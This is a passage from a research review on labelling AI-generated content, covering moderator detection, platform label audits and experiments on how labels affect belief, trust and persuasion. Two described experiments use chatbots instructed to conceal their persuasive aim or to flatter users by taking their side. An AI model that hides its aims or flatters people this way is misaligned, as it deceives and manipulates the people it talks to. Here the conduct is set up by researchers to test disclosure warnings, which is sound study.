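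*There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023) reports interviews held in the summer of 2023 with 15 moderators, who together moderated more than 100 subreddits. A moderator of r/CryptoCurrency, which had 6.7 million subscribers, said the community at first let people use AI for part of a post if they mentioned it. The moderator described "lots of abuse, people not mentioning it", and said that quality fell and the community decided on a ban.

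This is one moderator's account, but the difficulty is general. People who won't admit to using AI when a label is required will also hide it under a ban, so moderators have to detect undisclosed use under either rule, and a ban only keeps out the posts that people would have labelled.

Detecting AI content was slow. Twelve of the 15 moderators looked for telltale patterns in the content, and six checked the poster's account and earlier behaviour. Six pasted text into commercial AI detectors but did not fully trust them. One had tried a detector that flagged every poem as AI-written. A moderator of r/AskHistorians, where answers are long, complained that people can produce AI text very quickly but a moderator has to read all of it to judge it. Moderators also worried about banning somebody who had not used AI, and one described watching a suspected user before acting.

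Seven of the moderators Lloyd and colleagues interviewed thought that people posted less AI content once there was a rule. Nobody had checked, and a moderator who misses well-made AI posts would have the same impression. The researchers chose communities that restricted AI, so the interviews provide little evidence about moderators who are happy to allow it.

Most of these moderators were confident in their methods. Ordinary users can be overconfident too. In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), a study of knowledge-sharing sites, most survey respondents believed they could tell AI posts from human ones, but people interviewed at length often struggled to.

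The subreddit r/RealOrAI offers a way to measure how accurate such judgments are. Members post pictures, videos and recordings, and others argue over whether they are real. Some posters already know the answer and send it privately to a bot, which reveals it after 12 hours. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, Elmas (2026) compared the community's verdict with the answer for 285 such posts from 2025 and 2026. The community was right about 72% of them. It missed 24 of the 119 AI-made items and wrongly called 55 of the 166 real ones AI.

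A third of the genuine items drew a false accusation, and the odds of one grew by roughly 16% a month. Members were becoming more suspicious of everything, so they caught more AI-made items but also wrongly suspected more real ones. About 70% of the comments that gave reasons relied on visible or audible features, such as lighting or anatomy, and only 4% on tracing the item to its source. In digital art, the category closest to posters, the community wrongly suspected 5 of 23 human-made works, a sample too small to be sure of the rate.

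These cases were harder than those a pub usually gets, since people submit items to this forum as a challenge. But the results suggest that venue managers may wrongly suspect more than the 10% of human-made flyers assumed in the earlier example. Suppose a manager with this community's overall error rates receives 100 flyers, 20 of them AI-made. The manager would reject about 16 AI-made flyers and 26 human-made ones, so most of the rejections would be mistakes.

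### How book buyers guess when they see no label

Amazon requires people who publish through its Kindle service to tell the company about AI-generated content, but as of early 2026 it did not pass this information on to buyers. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of bestselling books in eight categories and used a language model to find those that suspected AI authorship. The model flagged 38 (4.4%), but two of these were not accusations of AI use.

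Suspicion was heavily concentrated. Books about generative AI drew 13 of the 38 flags from only 37 critical reviews, and all 13 concerned three titles. Gardening came next, with 8 flags in 141 reviews. The other 36 reviewers, once Dibia had set the two errors aside, relied mainly on these cues:

| Main reason for suspecting AI | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Style of the prose, such as many dashes | 8 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
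| No reason given | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as odd pictures | 4 |
| An author who seems not to exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's earlier work | 1 |

Some reviewers gave specific reasons for suspecting AI. Readers of a gardening guide reported that they could find no trace of its author, and others noticed strange figures in a colouring book. But two reviewers said that books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, were AI-generated. They seem to have used the term to mean that the books were bad. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13% of those for books about AI also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% of those for books about history, gardening or self-help.

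The effect on sellers is less clear. About 68% of the flagged reviews gave one star, compared with 50% of the other critical reviews. Suspicion of AI may have lowered the ratings, or readers who were already disappointed may have blamed AI. Books with flagged reviews did not sell noticeably worse. Their median position on Amazon's category lists was 5.5, compared with 7 for the other books (lower is better). *The ChatGPT Millionaire* kept an average of 4.1 stars even though reviewers suspected AI in half of its 18 critical reviews in the sample. But Dibia looked only at bestsellers, so any book whose sales collapsed because of suspicion would be missing from the data.

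### How much the platforms label

Unlike a subreddit, large platforms can also read the markings that image generators put into files. The Digital Services Act lists prominent labels among the measures these platforms can take against serious risks to the public, but it does not require them to label deep fakes.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026. All four add some labels automatically and let users label their own posts. TikTok and YouTube require users to label only realistic content, Instagram requires them to label realistic video and audio but not still images, and X does not require them to label anything. None of the four therefore requires a café to label an AI-made cartoon flyer.

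To see what the platforms label in practice, the researchers examined 500 posts by hand, using the European Commission's definition of a deep fake. They found 400 of the posts by searching for sensitive subjects such as floods, wars and politicians. Of these, 43 were deep fakes, and 14 of the 43 (33%) carried a platform's AI label. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly a half. The researchers counted a post as artificial only if they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes, which platforms may also find hardest to catch.

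They then ran a more controlled test. They used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street, uploaded them, and checked a day later whether the platform had added a label:

| Platform | Uploads labelled automatically |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |

In total, the platforms labelled 36 of the 59 cases, or 61%. In 18 of the 23 cases without a label, the original file carried a marking that free tools could read, so missing markings explain few of the failures. For example, Instagram and X labelled the picture from ChatGPT, but TikTok did not. Viewers may therefore see no label even when a provider does everything Article 50(2) requires.

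Reposting makes this worse, because most of the original markings had gone when the researchers downloaded their uploads again. The markings that Google's and OpenAI's own tools can read generally survived. Somebody who saves a ChatGPT flyer from Instagram and posts it in a neighbourhood group probably passes on the watermark but not the metadata.

People did not always see the labels that platforms added. In the full collection of 10,722 posts, 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and 18% of those on YouTube appeared only in the post's description, where viewers have to tap once or twice to find them. A business that relied on such a label for a deep fake would probably fall short of Article 50, as it would if it relied on a QR code.

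Labelling seems to be improving. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, a 2025 audit of Instagram and TikTok, found labels on only 3 of 13 Instagram posts with AI imagery, and creators had added all but one of the labels on TikTok. By the summer of 2026, creators had added only about 40% of the labels on the two platforms, so automatic labelling now accounts for many of them. The samples are too different for an exact comparison. The 2026 audit also took place before the grace period for marking the output of older generators ended, so a repeat might find more labels.

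On X, readers sometimes add the AI disclosure themselves in Community Notes, which users write to correct posts or add context. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) reports that about 11% of the notes in its collection mentioned AI, but fewer than 1% of the posts did. Posts that attract a note are unusual, so these figures don't represent X as a whole. They do show that someone other than the poster often reveals how a picture was made.

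### What a missing label tells the reader

When only some AI-made items are labelled, people can learn less from the absence of a label. Suppose a community website has 100 flyers, 60 of them AI-made. The organisers label 20 of the AI-made flyers, a third, which is close to the rate for deep fakes in the 2026 audit, and none of the human-made ones. That leaves 80 unlabelled flyers, 40 of them AI-made.

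A reader who sees a label can be sure that AI was involved. A reader who sees none has learned very little, because the chance that the flyer is AI-made has only fallen from 60% to 50%. The result changes slowly as more organisers comply:

| Share of AI-made flyers with a label | Flyers without a label | AI-made flyers among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| A third | 80 | 40 (50%) |
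| Two thirds | 60 | 20 (33%) |
| Nine tenths | 46 | 6 (13%) |

If a share *a* of all flyers is AI-made and organisers label a share *r* of those, the chance that an unlabelled flyer is AI-made is *a*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *ar*). This chance depends on how common AI-made flyers are as well as on how often organisers label them. Only 11% of the posts on sensitive subjects that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined were deep fakes. An unlabelled post was unlikely to be a deep fake mainly because deep fakes were rare, since the missing label lowered the chance only from 11% to about 8%.

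A missing label should therefore barely affect how a reader judges a flyer. Readers may still take the missing label as a sign that the flyer is genuine, which researchers call the implied truth effect, but only an experiment can show whether they do.

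## Experiments on whether labels change belief and trust

Experimenters usually assign people at random to see the same item with or without a label. In a large enough sample, the two groups will be similar in age, politics and attitudes to AI, so any difference in their responses that is too large to be chance must be due to the label.

Some researchers instead show everyone a mixture of labelled and unlabelled items, and vary which items are labelled so that each one is seen with a label by some participants and without it by others. This takes fewer people, because researchers can compare each person's answers about the two kinds of item. But participants can more easily guess what the experiment is about.

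### How to read an effect size

Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some participants, chosen at random, were told that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT. The others saw a loading symbol with no mention of AI. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it.

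Whether 0.43 points is a large gap depends on how much people's answers vary. The standard deviation, the usual measure of that variation, was a little under 0.95. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives an effect size, known as Cohen's *d*, of 0.46. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An effect of 0.46 means that in a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had not seen the disclosure would trust the director more about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the disclosure had no effect.

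The effect size is only an estimate. With 94 people, the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to almost 0.9.

### A news article shown to British adults

Most experiments on AI labels use online volunteers, whose reactions may not be typical. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, instead used a panel recruited from random British addresses. In mid-2024 they showed 3,861 people an illustrated article, laid out like a BBC News page, about universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone).

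About half the participants saw the line "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" at the end of the article, with a round AI icon. The researchers also randomly varied whether the article only praised the policy or gave both sides. Some participants, again chosen at random, first read a short explanation of generative AI, because many people in Britain still knew little about it. This made eight groups of roughly 450 to 530 people.

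| Outcome | Scale | Change with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy of the article | 5 points | −0.16 |
| Interest in learning more about the policy | 4 points | −0.10 |
| Support for the policy | 5 points | −0.02 (could be chance) |
| Concern about misinformation in online news | 5 points | −0.01 (could be chance) |

The fall in perceived accuracy is real but small, equivalent to one reader in six lowering their rating by a point and nobody else changing theirs. The sample was large enough for the lack of change in the last two rows to be informative. For support, a fall of much more than a tenth of a point is unlikely. People became slightly more doubtful about the article but didn't change their minds about the policy or become more worried about online news in general.

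The label's effect on perceived accuracy did not clearly differ between one-sided and balanced articles. The effect was smaller among people who had read the explanation of generative AI. The label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points in that group and by roughly 0.24 among those who had not read it. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, expecting the explanation to make people more suspicious of the label.

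The researchers suggest that part of the penalty came from unfamiliarity with AI. If so, the penalty has probably shrunk since 2024, as more people have used chatbots. But the researchers tested many combinations of factors and outcomes, and this result was only just statistically significant, so it needs repeating.

### True and false posts with labelled pictures

The British experiment had no false version of the article, so it could not show whether a label helps people reject false claims. Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, and their colleagues tested this in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. In April 2025 they showed 24 mock social media posts, each with a picture and a claim, to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU, and asked them whether they believed each claim.

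The posts paired true or false claims with AI-made or human-made pictures, with six posts for each combination, so that the researchers could separate how a picture was made from whether the claim was true. For example, AI-made pictures accompanied a false claim that a migrant mob had stormed a hospital in Birmingham and a true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of the television series *Wednesday*.

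One group of participants saw no labels. Another saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI-made picture. In a third group, a third of the pictures were wrongly labelled, so that some AI-made pictures had no label and some human-made ones had one. Compared with people who saw no labels, the two groups that saw them responded like this:

| Picture | Claim | Belief in the claim when labels were in use |
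|---|---|---|
| AI-made | False | Lower |
| AI-made | True | Lower |
| Human-made | False | Higher |
| Human-made | True | No clear change |

Legislators would want only the change in the top row, and it was modest. People correctly rejected false claims with AI-made pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% of the time when it did not, a difference of about three percentage points.

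Despite this benefit, people who saw labels were slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was tiny (an effect size of 0.05) and barely statistically significant. Participants seem to have treated "AI-generated" as a hint that the claim was false. The researchers had also considered the possibility that labels would make people think harder about every post, which would have improved their judgments overall.

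The shortcut was useless by design in this experiment, because half the claims were false whether or not AI had made the picture. It might work better on a real platform. If people who spread false stories use AI-made pictures more often than honest people do, a label is some evidence against the claim. The shortcut would become less reliable as more honest organisers used AI for their pictures, as many already do for flyers.

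People kept relying on labels even when some were wrong. Those whose labelling contained errors were more likely to believe false claims with AI-made pictures than those who saw only correct labels. Many participants distrusted the labels even when they were accurate. In the group that saw only correct labels, 67% said afterwards that they had noticed unlabelled AI-made pictures, although there were none. The question may have suggested this to them, but people can evidently doubt a labelling system and still be influenced by it.

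### What readers infer from unlabelled items

Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false news stories made unlabelled stories more credible, because readers assumed those had passed a check. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues note in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) that this "implied truth effect" persists even when experimenters explain how the labelling works.

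An AI label gives readers even less reason to infer that unlabelled items are true, since nobody has checked their claims. Yet in the CISPA experiment, people were more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures when other posts had AI labels. This fits the implied truth effect, but if people simply trusted unlabelled posts more, they should also have believed more of the true claims with human-made pictures, and they did not. The researchers suggest another explanation, that labels draw attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as using a genuine photograph out of context.

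Experiments also disagree about whether AI labels on some items affect how people judge unlabelled ones. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Altay and Gilardi found no such effect when they put AI labels on news headlines. People may treat pictures and text differently, or the effect may be too small to appear reliably.

How much a label affects trust can also depend on what readers believe about the surrounding items. Jakesch and colleagues showed participants identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by people, and described them as either human-written or AI-written. According to Mitrevska and colleagues' summary, calling a profile AI-written reduced trust only when readers believed the set contained both kinds. Jakesch and colleagues named this the Replicant Effect.

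A likely reason is that readers of a mixed set can compare hosts who made an effort with hosts who apparently did not. When they think every host used AI, they can't use that to tell hosts apart. But distrust doesn't always depend on a mixed set, because the British participants read only one article and still rated it lower when it had a label. They may have compared it with the human-written news they were used to.

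Most noticeboards are mixed sets. Readers who see a label on one flyer also learn that some of the flyers around it are AI-made, so a rule requiring labels could itself create the conditions in which distrust arises. If nearly every flyer had a label, a single one would stand out much less.

### Trust in the person who discloses

An organiser may care less about whether people believe the flyer than about what they think of the person behind it. Schilke and Reimann studied this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants before they ran the one with the dismissal letter. In each experiment, people trusted somebody less after that person disclosed using AI. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gave three examples:

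- Students trusted a professor 16% less if the professor used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less if the designer disclosed AI use.

The examples with advertisements and graphic designers are the closest to a flyer. Trust fell even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. It also fell among participants who often used AI themselves. Schilke and Reimann wrote in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that a positive view of technology made the drop in trust slightly smaller.

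Much of the lost trust in these results may be a reaction to the use of AI rather than a penalty for being honest about it, because the comparison is mostly with people who appeared not to have used AI. In the experiment with the dismissal letter, participants who saw no disclosure had no reason to suspect ChatGPT and probably assumed that the director had written the letter himself.

Schilke and Reimann also compared people who admitted using AI with people whom somebody else exposed, for instance with an AI detector. Exposure reduced trust even more than admission did. The researchers concluded that being upfront may be the better policy, but this depends on how likely exposure is. If admitting AI use reduced customers' trust in an organiser by 20% and being found out reduced it by 30%, the organiser would lose less trust on average by keeping quiet unless the chance of exposure was above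 two thirds. The 30% is invented, and the calculation leaves out the ordinary reasons for being honest, but it suggests why labels are rare on flyers whose makers expect nobody to notice. Organisers have less reason to keep quiet if their flyer has the default ChatGPT look and their neighbours check images for signs of AI, such as extra fingers, because exposure is more likely.

A false accusation might do similar damage. The people exposed in these experiments had used AI, but neighbours who judge flyers by eye will sometimes wrongly accuse someone who had not.

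Schilke and Reimann investigated why trust falls. Before the dismissal-letter experiment, they asked people about an acquaintance in human resources who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. The 76 people who found this inappropriate wrote that the practice was unusual, that she was "taking the easy route", and that relying on AI for such a human task seemed insincere. In the experiment, the disclosure similarly made the director seem less typical, less committed and less authentic.

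The researchers think that people notice the unusual behaviour first and then start to doubt the person's effort and sincerity. They measured these impressions but did not vary them separately, so this order is plausible but untested. If it is right, the penalty should fade as AI use becomes ordinary. That would fit the British result, where a short explanation of AI softened the label's effect, but it fits less well with the loss of trust among people who already used AI often. The complaint about effort may also outlast the novelty, since most of the critics who would prefer a pencil drawing with stick figures have already seen many AI-made flyers.

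### The same picture described as human-made or AI-made

Experiments with art test whether a label changes how much people like a picture. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023) tested 119 people, who each saw 28 images with a random half labelled as AI-made. On average, people rated the images with AI labels 0.18 points lower. The gap was largest for how expensive an image seemed (0.45 points), and it was 0.30 points for how skilful the image seemed.

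The effect size of 0.51 is not comparable with the 0.46 for the dismissal letter. Here each person rated images with both labels, so the researchers could divide the average gap by how much that gap varied from person to person. People differed fairly little in how much lower they rated images labelled as AI-made, so even a gap of 0.18 points gives a medium effect size.

In *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence* (2025), 92 people each saw a set of artworks attributed either entirely to humans or entirely to AI. The average impression score was 5.12 for works attributed to humans and 4.47 for those attributed to AI. The paper reports an effect size of 0.22, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.7. People liked the supposedly AI-made works less and found them less sincere and less moving, while the difference in beauty was borderline statistically significant.

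The penalty also applies to human-made pictures labelled as AI-made. *Humans versus AI* (2023) describes an experiment by Chiarella and colleagues with two abstract paintings by humans. People tended to prefer whichever one the researchers had labelled as human-made. An earlier study by Chamberlain and colleagues suggests that effort matters here too, because people judged machine-made art less harshly after watching videos of robots making it.

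The penalty seems to depend on how much thought people give to a picture. In *Where does the bias begin?*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used only AI-made paintings, labelling some as human-made and others as AI-made. They had first checked that people could not reliably tell the paintings from human-made ones. In one experiment, the bias against AI labels was much smaller among participants who had to remember a four-digit number while they looked at each painting, which left them less able to reflect on it. In another experiment, a gallery-style description of about 30 words narrowed the gap between the two labels.

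People who pass a poster on the way to work are also distracted, so a label may have less effect on how much they like it than it has on someone studying a painting in a laboratory. The result with captions is harder to apply to flyers, because a flyer already explains what its picture is for and few people look for deeper meaning in a simple illustration.

### How people guess when nobody tells them

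Even without a label, people form beliefs about who made a picture, and those beliefs are closely tied to how much they like it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 readers of a blog judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made. Most also named a favourite. They called their own favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people called those same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The pattern held for both AI-made and human-made favourites.

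Even people who disliked AI art often chose an AI-made work as their favourite and believed a human had made it. Between a third and two fifths of respondents did this in every group, from the most hostile to AI art to the most favourable.

The test did not manipulate anything, so it cannot show whether people like a picture because they think a human made it or think a human made it because they like it. Chen and colleagues found the same link in an earlier experiment with poems, where 230 people rated each poem before guessing its author. With each extra point on a seven-point scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to think that a person had written the poem. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* (2026), listeners showed a similar pattern with music. They gave AI-made excerpts an average of 3.41 when they thought AI had made them, 3.78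 when they thought a person and an AI had worked together, and 4.28 when they thought a person had made them.

These results cast more doubt on people's ability to tell by eye whether a flyer is AI-made. If people take an appealing picture as a sign of a human maker, they will tend to mistake attractive AI-made flyers for human work and suspect ugly human-made ones of being AI-made. A truthful label would correct both mistakes, but organisers whose AI-made flyers people already like would welcome it least.

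### Brain responses and eye movements

People who see a label in an experiment may give the answers they think the researchers want. Mitrevska and colleagues therefore measured reactions that are harder to control. They showed 30 people AI-made and real faces. The faces appeared with no label, with "Made with AI" or with "Made by a human", and some labels were deliberately wrong. The researchers recorded eye movements and used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity at the scalp.

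Brain responses, measured by EEG, were almost identical for AI-made and real faces. Labels seemed to make more difference. An early response, 200 to 350 milliseconds after the face appeared, tended to be stronger when the face had a label. A slightly later response, which researchers link to re-evaluating what one sees, tended to be stronger when the label was wrong. But the plausible range for both effects included zero, so this evidence is only suggestive. The measure linked to emotional engagement did not change.

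The eye-movement evidence is clearer. A label led people to look at more points, each for a shorter time. It did not change how soon they first looked at a face, and total viewing time stayed about the same. Reading the label, which sat inside the picture, may explain some of the extra glances, but it cannot explain them all, because the increase occurred almost entirely with AI-made faces.

The researchers conclude that viewers could not reliably tell by looking whether a face was AI-made, and so relied on the label. This fits poorly with their preparatory study, in which they selected the AI-made faces that people most consistently recognised as artificial. The experiment gives some reason to think that labels affect how people examine a picture as well as what they say about it, but it did not measure trust and does not show that labels make people more careful or suspicious.

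### How far the results carry over to a flyer

None of these experiments tested a community flyer, event poster, charity appeal, picture of food or printed public notice. The closest to a public notice were the AI-generated messages about preventing health problems in a study by Lim and Schmälzle, which *That's another doom I haven't thought about* summarises. People rated these messages slightly lower when they knew the source.

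The results on accuracy probably apply least to ordinary event flyers. The British article made contestable claims about poverty and jobs, and the posts in the CISPA experiment were about news that participants knew might be false. A bake-sale flyer gives a date and a place, which parents have little reason to doubt, and labelling its picture of a gingerbread man as AI-made gives them little more. Participants in experiments also have to look at the item and answer questions about it, whereas a passer-by may never notice the label. A label on such a flyer should therefore affect belief even less than the labels in these studies, which had small effects.

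The results on liking should apply better to flyers, since an AI-made flyer is mostly a picture and people rated the same picture lower when they thought AI had made it. But those studies asked people to judge art, and someone reading a flyer to find out when the fair opens may not care how skilful the drawing is.

A label's effect on trust in the organiser is the hardest to predict. Schilke and Reimann point out that their follow-up experiment concerned a stranger and that the result might not apply to established relationships. Parents who know the volunteer behind a flyer have better evidence of her commitment than a label. A new café has no established reputation, and if it advertises handmade food, it might lose more trust than the experiments suggest, because the label would contradict how it presents itself.

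Even a small loss of belief could matter for the council's warning about thin ice. The council would need to label a realistic AI-made picture, and in the CISPA experiment, labels like this made people less likely to believe true claims. A few residents might take the label to mean that the danger is exaggerated. The council could avoid this by using a real photograph of the lake or no picture.

The opposite risk is that when honest organisers label their flyers, false ones on the same noticeboard become slightly more convincing. Flyers for events that do not exist will seldom carry a label, and readers may assume that unlabelled flyers have been checked.

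## Experiments on whether labels change persuasion and behaviour

Someone who trusts a labelled flyer slightly less may still go to the fair. In the British experiment with the news article, Wang and colleagues found that a label made the article seem less accurate but did not change support for the policy. To learn whether labels change more than people's ratings of a message, some researchers measure opinions before and after people see it. Others ask people whether they would share or like a post, which measures only their intentions. A few count real clicks, likes or sales.

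### A persuasive chatbot with the EU icon

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested the EU's icon in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. They asked 1,500 British adults to rate a policy from 0 to 100, exchange two to six messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rate the policy again. The study used 60 policies on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive. The chatbot relied on facts and evidence, and was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

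The chatbot was the same for everyone, and only the disclosure differed:

| What participants saw | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| The EU icon with "AI generated", and a statement that they were talking to a chatbot | 13.1 points |
| The same, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label did not make the chatbot less persuasive, even though people noticed it. They had to spend at least ten seconds on a page that showed it, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. Afterwards, 97.8% recalled it correctly. A likely reason is that people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In every group, including the one without a label, 98–99% knew this afterwards. Nearly 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

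The longer disclosure halved the chatbot's effect. It warned people that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted the instruction to hide this aim. The estimated effect was smaller for all 60 policies. People who saw this disclosure looked harder for flaws in the arguments, found the conversation more manipulative and felt less warmly towards the chatbot. They also favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

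Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the disclosure caused the effect. People may have resented the concealment more than the attempt to persuade them, in which case a campaign that was open about its aim from the start might lose less support. Participants also had to exchange at least two messages, whereas in a real campaign some people would read the warning and leave.

### What an equivalence test adds

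When researchers report "no significant effect", the label may have had no effect, or the experiment may have been too small to detect one. An experiment with 40 people would probably find no significant effect for almost any label.

An equivalence test can distinguish between these possibilities. Before collecting data, researchers choose the smallest effect they would consider important. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 3.7 points in either direction, an effect size of about 0.15. They then tested separately whether the label's true effect was above −3.7 points and whether it was below +3.7. Researchers can conclude that any effect is too small to matter only if the data clearly support both claims.

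This means checking whether the 90% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, lies entirely between the two limits. Here the interval ran from −1.97 to +2.08 points, so the result passed the test. The best estimate was 0.06 points, smaller than the half-point gap in the table because the researchers adjusted for people's initial opinions and for the policy they discussed.

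The choice of limit is a judgment. A label that reduced the effect by 3.7 points would remove nearly 30% of the chatbot's influence, and some regulators would consider even half that reduction worthwhile. But the interval is narrower than the limits, and it makes a reduction of more than about two points, or a sixth of the chatbot's influence, unlikely.

### Policy messages whose author people did not know

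Readers often can't tell who wrote a leaflet, so a label on one might matter more than a label on a chatbot. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested labels on written messages, which are closer to leaflets, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

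On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points out of 100. Support rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than without any label (plausible range −1.73 to +1.96). The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

Among participants who saw no label, 31% thought AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. The label therefore gave many people new information but made little difference. This suggests that the EU icon might not have weakened the chatbot's arguments even if people had not already known they were talking to a chatbot.

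However, the label described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some distrust. Older participants were also less persuaded by a message with the AI label than by the same message with the human one.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes other experiments in which people responded worse to messages labelled as AI-written. In a study of vaccine messages, for instance, participants clearly preferred those attributed to human authorities. But people can dislike a message, or call its argument weak, and still change their minds after reading it. Gallegos and colleagues note that ratings of political content don't reliably predict how persuasive it is, which may explain part of the disagreement between experiments.

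### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

A sharper warning might work where a plain AI label is too weak. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Their 2,610 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side.

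One group saw no label. A second saw the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth saw the same warning plus a statement that such agreement harms people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any measure compared with no label. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, with effect sizes between 0.11 and 0.18. But neither warning clearly changed how far people believed they had been in the right, or whether they meant to apologise or make amends.

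The warnings' effects on opinions of the chatbot and on its influence differ less than the paper's title suggests. The stronger warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, compared with 0.11 for perceived objectivity. Reductions in that belief of up to about 0.2 remained plausible, which is more than the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had set as the smallest effect of interest. The result for making amends is firmer, because the most severe warning is unlikely to have increased people's willingness to do so by as much as 0.15.

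These warnings had less effect than the disclosure of persuasive intent in the British chatbot experiment, possibly because they were general. They described what the chatbot might do, whereas the British participants read what their chatbot would try to make them believe. The experiments also measured different outcomes, and people may find it easier to reconsider a policy than their own part in a quarrel. Still, the comparison gives some reason to prefer specific notices, such as "about five stalls this weekend", to general warnings.

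### Labels about origin and labels about harm

In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues compared origin labels, such as "AI-Generated", with harm labels, such as "Misleading", in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-made picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how far they believed the post's claim.

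Every label reduced belief. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" reduced it by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label identifying the picture as AI-made and warning that it could mislead reduced belief by 0.34.

The "AI-Generated" label reduced intentions to share by only 0.04 in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, and both changes could be due to chance. The labels in the first experiment that did not mention AI, including "False" and "Manipulated", did make people less willing to share. In the second experiment, the effects on sharing and liking were smaller, and many were not significant once Wittenberg and colleagues allowed for the number of tests, so the evidence that harm labels discourage sharing comes mostly from the first experiment.

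People often share things for reasons other than believing them, for instance because they are funny. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) tested warnings on false posts and found that trust in a post was only weakly correlated with willingness to share it (0.3, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Most of the warnings reduced both, but they had less effect on willingness to share.

AI labels on text may discourage sharing more than those on pictures. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found in experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain that labelling a headline as AI-generated made people less willing to share it, whether it was true or false. Participants assumed that AI had produced the whole story. A label on a picture may suggest less AI involvement, because a person could still have written the post around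 it. But a 2025 study with 911 participants, summarised in Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, found no significant overall change in how likely people were to like, comment or share.

A German experiment found that harm labels were not clearly better than origin labels even at reducing belief. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users a mix of real and AI-made pictures in April 2025. Labels reading "AI-generated" and "Misleading" both made people less likely to believe that the events in AI-made pictures had happened, by about 0.27 standard deviations on average. But the small print under "Misleading" also said that the post contained AI-generated media, so the experiment did not test a harm label on its own against an origin label.

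Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that people who saw labels on some pictures became slightly more likely to believe unlabelled ones. This increase was about a fifth as large as the labels' direct effect, and it strengthens the evidence for an implied truth effect with pictures.

The American results are fairly reassuring for an honest organiser, since they suggest that followers would still share a post labelled "AI generated". They also mean that the label would do little to stop people sharing a flyer for an event that doesn't exist. However, Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading pictures, so they could not show how a label affects whether people share a harmless cartoon.

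### Clicks on labelled advertisements

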